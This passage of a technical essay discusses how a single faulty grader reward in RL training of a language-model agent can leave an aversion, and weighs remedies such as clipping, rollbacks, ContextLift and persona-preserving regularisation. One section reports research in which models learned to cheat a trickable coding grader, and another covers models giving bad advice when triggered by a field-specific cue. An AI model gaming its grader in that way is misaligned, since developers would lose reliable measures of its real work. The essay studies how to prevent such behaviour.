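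Part of that speed comes from larger updates. For groups of eight, by their formula, the average squared length of the random part of the gradient is 1.7 times that in GRPO, and the model moves away from its starting point faster. Ranking also gives a meaningless difference between scores of 0.50 and 0.51 as much weight as a real one.

SignBalance, which Wang, Basu and colleagues propose to counter lucky guesses, would make the Alice case worse. It gives every correct attempt an advantage of +1 and every wrong attempt −n₊/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong attempts in the group, so that the total is zero. A lone success in a group of 16 therefore gets +1, compared with 3.75 in GRPO using the sample standard deviation, but a lone failure in a group of eight gets −7, compared with −2.47. In a batch of 125 groups, with the others evenly split between correct and wrong attempts,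 the lone failure's share of the total squared advantages rises from 0.7% with GRPO to nearly 5% with SignBalance.

SignBalance improved a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight maths tests, from 34.2 with GRPO to 36.6. Most of the gain came from multiple-choice tests. On MATH-500, where the model must write out an answer, the score fell from 56.6 to 53.6.

### Whether damping slows learning

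That drop supports an objection to damping in general, which is that rare successes often carry the most useful signal. Suppose the model solves a problem by reasoning with probability p_r and otherwise guesses correctly with probability p_g. The share of its successes that come from reasoning is

$$\frac{p_r}{p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g}$$

If p_r is 5%, skill accounts for only 17% of successes on a four-option question, but 98% on a problem where a guess works once in a thousand times. Reducing the weight of rare successes therefore removes mostly lucky guesses on the four-option question, but mostly skilled solutions on the other problem.

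Two reports on reinforcement learning suggest that discarding training signal can worsen results. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports higher scores on maths and coding tests, with stable training, from keeping gradients that PPO's usual clipping discards. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) reports that removing some of the gradients from failed attempts made training more stable, but removing too many made the model's responses less varied and its results worse.

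The objection is much weaker against a range check, because a rare success earns an ordinary reward of 1 and passes the check. It applies fully to a rule that quarantines every attempt unlike the rest of its group. Developers should therefore quarantine attempts with impossible rewards automatically, and inspect other outliers before deciding whether to train on them.

### Limiting one episode's share of the update

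Clipping can limit the effect of a bad reward that gets through, but only if the threshold is low enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical threshold for the length of the whole gradient. Most gradients in the Klear-Reasoner runs had a length between 0.05 and 0.08, so a gradient would have to be more than 12 times its usual length to be clipped at that threshold. The unprotected Alice episode makes the gradient of a 1,000-episode batch only about three times as long, so a threshold of 1.0 would not clip it in runs like these.

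Lowering the threshold for whole-batch clipping shortens the update, but the outlier still mostly determines its direction. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) describes clipping the whole batch as equivalent to changing the learning rate. Clipping each episode's gradient separately prevents the outlier from dominating. In the earlier batch of 999 gradients of length 1 and one of length 100, whole-batch clipping left the outlier with a component of 30, against 9.5 for all the others combined. Clipping each gradient to a length of at most 1 reduces the outlier's contribution to 1, while the others together contribute about 32.

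In *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) tested whether clipping each example's gradient reduces memorization in speech recognition models. They added recordings of random words, played at four times normal speed, to the training data. A model could transcribe these recordings accurately only by memorizing them. Clipping removed nearly all of this memorization, even for recordings that appeared 16 times.

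The protection made training 30% to 53% slower and raised the word error rate by a relative 2.3% to 11.5%. Clipping the average gradient of the four examples on each processor added almost no training time and protected nearly as well, though less well for recordings that appeared many times. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, found that a similar shortcut, clipping each part of a batch before adding the parts together, worked better for a small GPT-2 model than clipping only the total.

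These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, and clipping each attempt separately can cause a problem in GRPO. Suppose a run without division clips every attempt's gradient in the Alice group to the same length. The penalized attempt then counts as −1 and each of the seven successes as +1, so the advantages no longer add up to zero. Anything that all eight responses share gets a net push of +6 instead of none. Clipping the group's combined gradient would avoid this, because it shrinks all eight contributions by the same factor.

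### Resetting momentum, skipping and rolling back

Adam spreads most of an isolated gradient spike's effect over about 22 updates. A developer who notices the bug immediately can therefore prevent most of the resulting weight change by restoring Adam's running averages from before the spike. After those updates, restoring the averages does little except return later steps to their normal size.

Routine resets are too infrequent for this purpose. The SPAM optimizer of Huang and colleagues resets both averages every 500 updates, so a spike usually takes effect long before the next reset. SPAM also shrinks any gradient that is more than about 70 times its usual size, but the Alice spike is far smaller than that for most weights. In pretraining, SPAM lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 16.1 to 14.7. Resetting too often made results worse, as did skipping the 150-update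 learning-rate warmup after each reset.

Developers can also skip a suspicious update. This discards the whole batch of 1,000 episodes, whereas removing the Alice group discards only eight, but it is reasonable if the cause of a large gradient isn't clear.

The surest way to undo the update is to return to a checkpoint saved before it. Huang and colleagues describe restarting from a checkpoint and skipping the affected data as the most common response to pretraining spikes. This requires saving checkpoints often, having someone watch the run, and using computing time to repeat the lost updates. New pretraining spikes can still appear later because the model's state helps cause them, but the −100 will return only if nobody fixes the grader.

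A rollback also discards everything useful the model learned after the checkpoint. If a developer discovers at update 6,000 that the bug occurred at update 2,000, rolling back loses 4,000 updates, even though ordinary training may already have removed the bug's effect.

### Varying the context during training

A cue is less likely to gain a lasting association if it appears with many different outcomes. A developer could draw customer names from a pool of 50 and assign them at random to 100,000 prompts. Each name would then appear about 2,000 times, so if one extreme episode taught the model a false link between the name Alice and that episode's outcome, later episodes with the same name could correct it.

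In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested a related method on models that had learned to give bad advice in one field. As in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, mixing in ordinary examples of good behaviour only hid the problem, and the bad answers returned when a question began with a sentence about that field. The good examples had never included such sentences, so the models could still use those sentences as a cue.

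ContextLift copies opening sentences from random training prompts and adds them to half of the good examples, without changing the answers. For instance, someone who describes a legal problem and then asks for a recipe still gets a normal recipe. The developer doesn't need to know which field is affected or which examples are harmful.

Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice in each field, plus 20% as many good examples. The table gives the percentage of answers that were bad when a general question followed a sentence about the field.

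| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half with sentences from everyday chats | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| ContextLift | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Repeating ordinary examples without an added sentence didn't help, so the benefit came from the added context. Sentences from everyday chats provided much of that benefit, which suggests that varied background details could also protect against cues nobody suspects.

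The method covers only the kinds of context in the added examples, and Mai and Kaczér tested only one model, using supervised training. The models also still gave bad advice when users asked for advice in the field itself. In the Alice case, the equivalent would be to add her name and YAML files to ordinary tasks that the agent already handles well. Copying real prompts to do this would mean training on customers' personal details again.

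Persona-preserving regularization, the training penalty that Zhao and colleagues propose, protects the model's behaviour under its default prompt. During reinforcement learning, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta;\, s_{\text{train}}) + w\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}})\big)$$

The first term is the usual objective under the training prompt. The second measures how far the model's responses under the default prompt have moved from those of the starting model, and w sets the strength of the penalty.

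Zhao and colleagues tested this with GRPO on coding problems whose grader could be tricked. With standard training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the prompt. The penalty reduced this to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts and left accuracy about the same. A similar penalty under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but it prevented most of the improvement in coding. Inoculation prompting, which can leave the instruction as a trigger, reduced cheating only to between 23% and 45%.

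In supervised training, however, the penalty confined a behaviour to its context instead of removing it. With the penalty, models trained to mention goblins under one prompt did so in 61.0% of responses under that prompt and 4.5% under others. Without it, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. For an unwanted aversion, this may be the opposite of what a developer wants, because the penalty could turn a general reluctance to edit files, which is easy to notice, into one that appears only for Alice.

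Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method removed cheating entirely in reinforcement learning because the model rarely tried to cheat, so training had little cheating to reward. A single false penalty doesn't depend on repeated attempts, so the same protection may not apply.

### Counter-examples and the return of fear

If testing shows that a model has an aversion to a cue, the obvious repair is to train it on successful tasks that contain the cue. This resembles extinction in animals, in which an animal that fears a tone once paired with a shock hears the tone repeatedly without the shock, and its fear declines. But the fear can return after a delay, in a different place or after a new shock. Psychologists therefore generally think that extinction adds new learning about the tone and leaves much of the original association in place.

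A saved model's aversion may return in a different context, though it can't return just because time passes. The models that Mai and Kaczér trained with ordinary good examples gave bad answers to only 1.9% to 5.6% of plain questions, but to many more when a sentence about the field appeared. Counter-examples for Alice should therefore cover several tasks and file formats. The developer should then test the repair on tasks unlike those in the counter-examples, and include some tasks for other customers so that the agent doesn't start favouring Alice.

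Reinforcement learning may repair an aversion slowly because the agent seldom tries the avoided action. Larger groups are more likely to include an attempt. If the agent edits YAML files for Alice with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one edit rises from about 34% in a group of eight to 81% in a group of 32. A lone successful edit among 32 gets an advantage of about 5.5 in standard GRPO but only 1 with SignBalance, so damping rare successes would also slow the repair. Supervised training on a few good edits avoids the problem because the agent doesn't have to find them itself.

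Sun and colleagues, who studied how the word "vermilion" spread to unrelated sentences, tested two ways to reduce this priming. Their "stepping-stone" method adds intermediate explanations to a text before training to make the keyword less surprising. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, it reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. It can't repair a model that has already learned the text. It also suits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model writes its own responses and rewriting them could make them less likely under the current model.

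The other method, "ignore-topk", discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model still memorized the text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Discarding 4% had only a mild effect. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and can't explain why it works.

A developer who has checkpoints from just before and after the bug could try removing the largest weight changes between them. This might work well for a rare name, whose input weights can move much further than most under Adam. But Sun and colleagues tested both methods only on supervised learning, so the developer would need to check that the aversion had gone and that the agent could still do its job.

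### What to do about the Alice episode

The choice between testing and rolling back depends partly on how much compute each takes. A quick check uses YAML and JSON tasks to compare the model from just before the bug with the model from about 25 updates after it. With 2,000 tasks for each combination of model and format, the check takes 8,000 attempts, the same number as eight training batches. It can detect a difference of about 2.5 percentage points, but can't show whether the episode caused it. A full test with two branches, eight seeds and 300 updates per branch takes 4,800 updates. If the bug is only 100 updates old, rolling back takes much less compute than finding out whether it did any harm.

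The table assumes that the developer fixes the grader in every case. The actions are judgements based on the estimated size of the update, because no experiment has established a safe limit.

| Configuration | What the developer logged | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Any, before the update | A reward outside the range 0 to 1 | Remove the attempt, recalculate the group's advantages and continue |
| Division by the group's standard deviation, groups of eight | One −100 and a normal gradient length | Ignore the episode |
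| Division by the group's standard deviation, groups of eight | False failures on many YAML tasks | Test for an aversion to YAML, and add counter-examples or roll back if there is one |
| No division, batch of 1,000, gradient clipped at its usual length | One −100 and a clipped gradient | Run the quick check, and follow any difference with a full test or a rollback, whichever is cheaper |
| No division, batch of 1,000, clipping threshold too high to act | One −100 and a gradient about three times its usual length | Roll back if the bug is at most a few hundred updates old, and otherwise test first |
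| No division, batch of 100, clipping threshold too high to act | One −100 and a gradient about ten times its usual length | Roll back, unless so much training has followed that a full test is cheaper |
| Any, after the update | Reward that stays low, or responses that become repetitive | Roll back without testing for an aversion |
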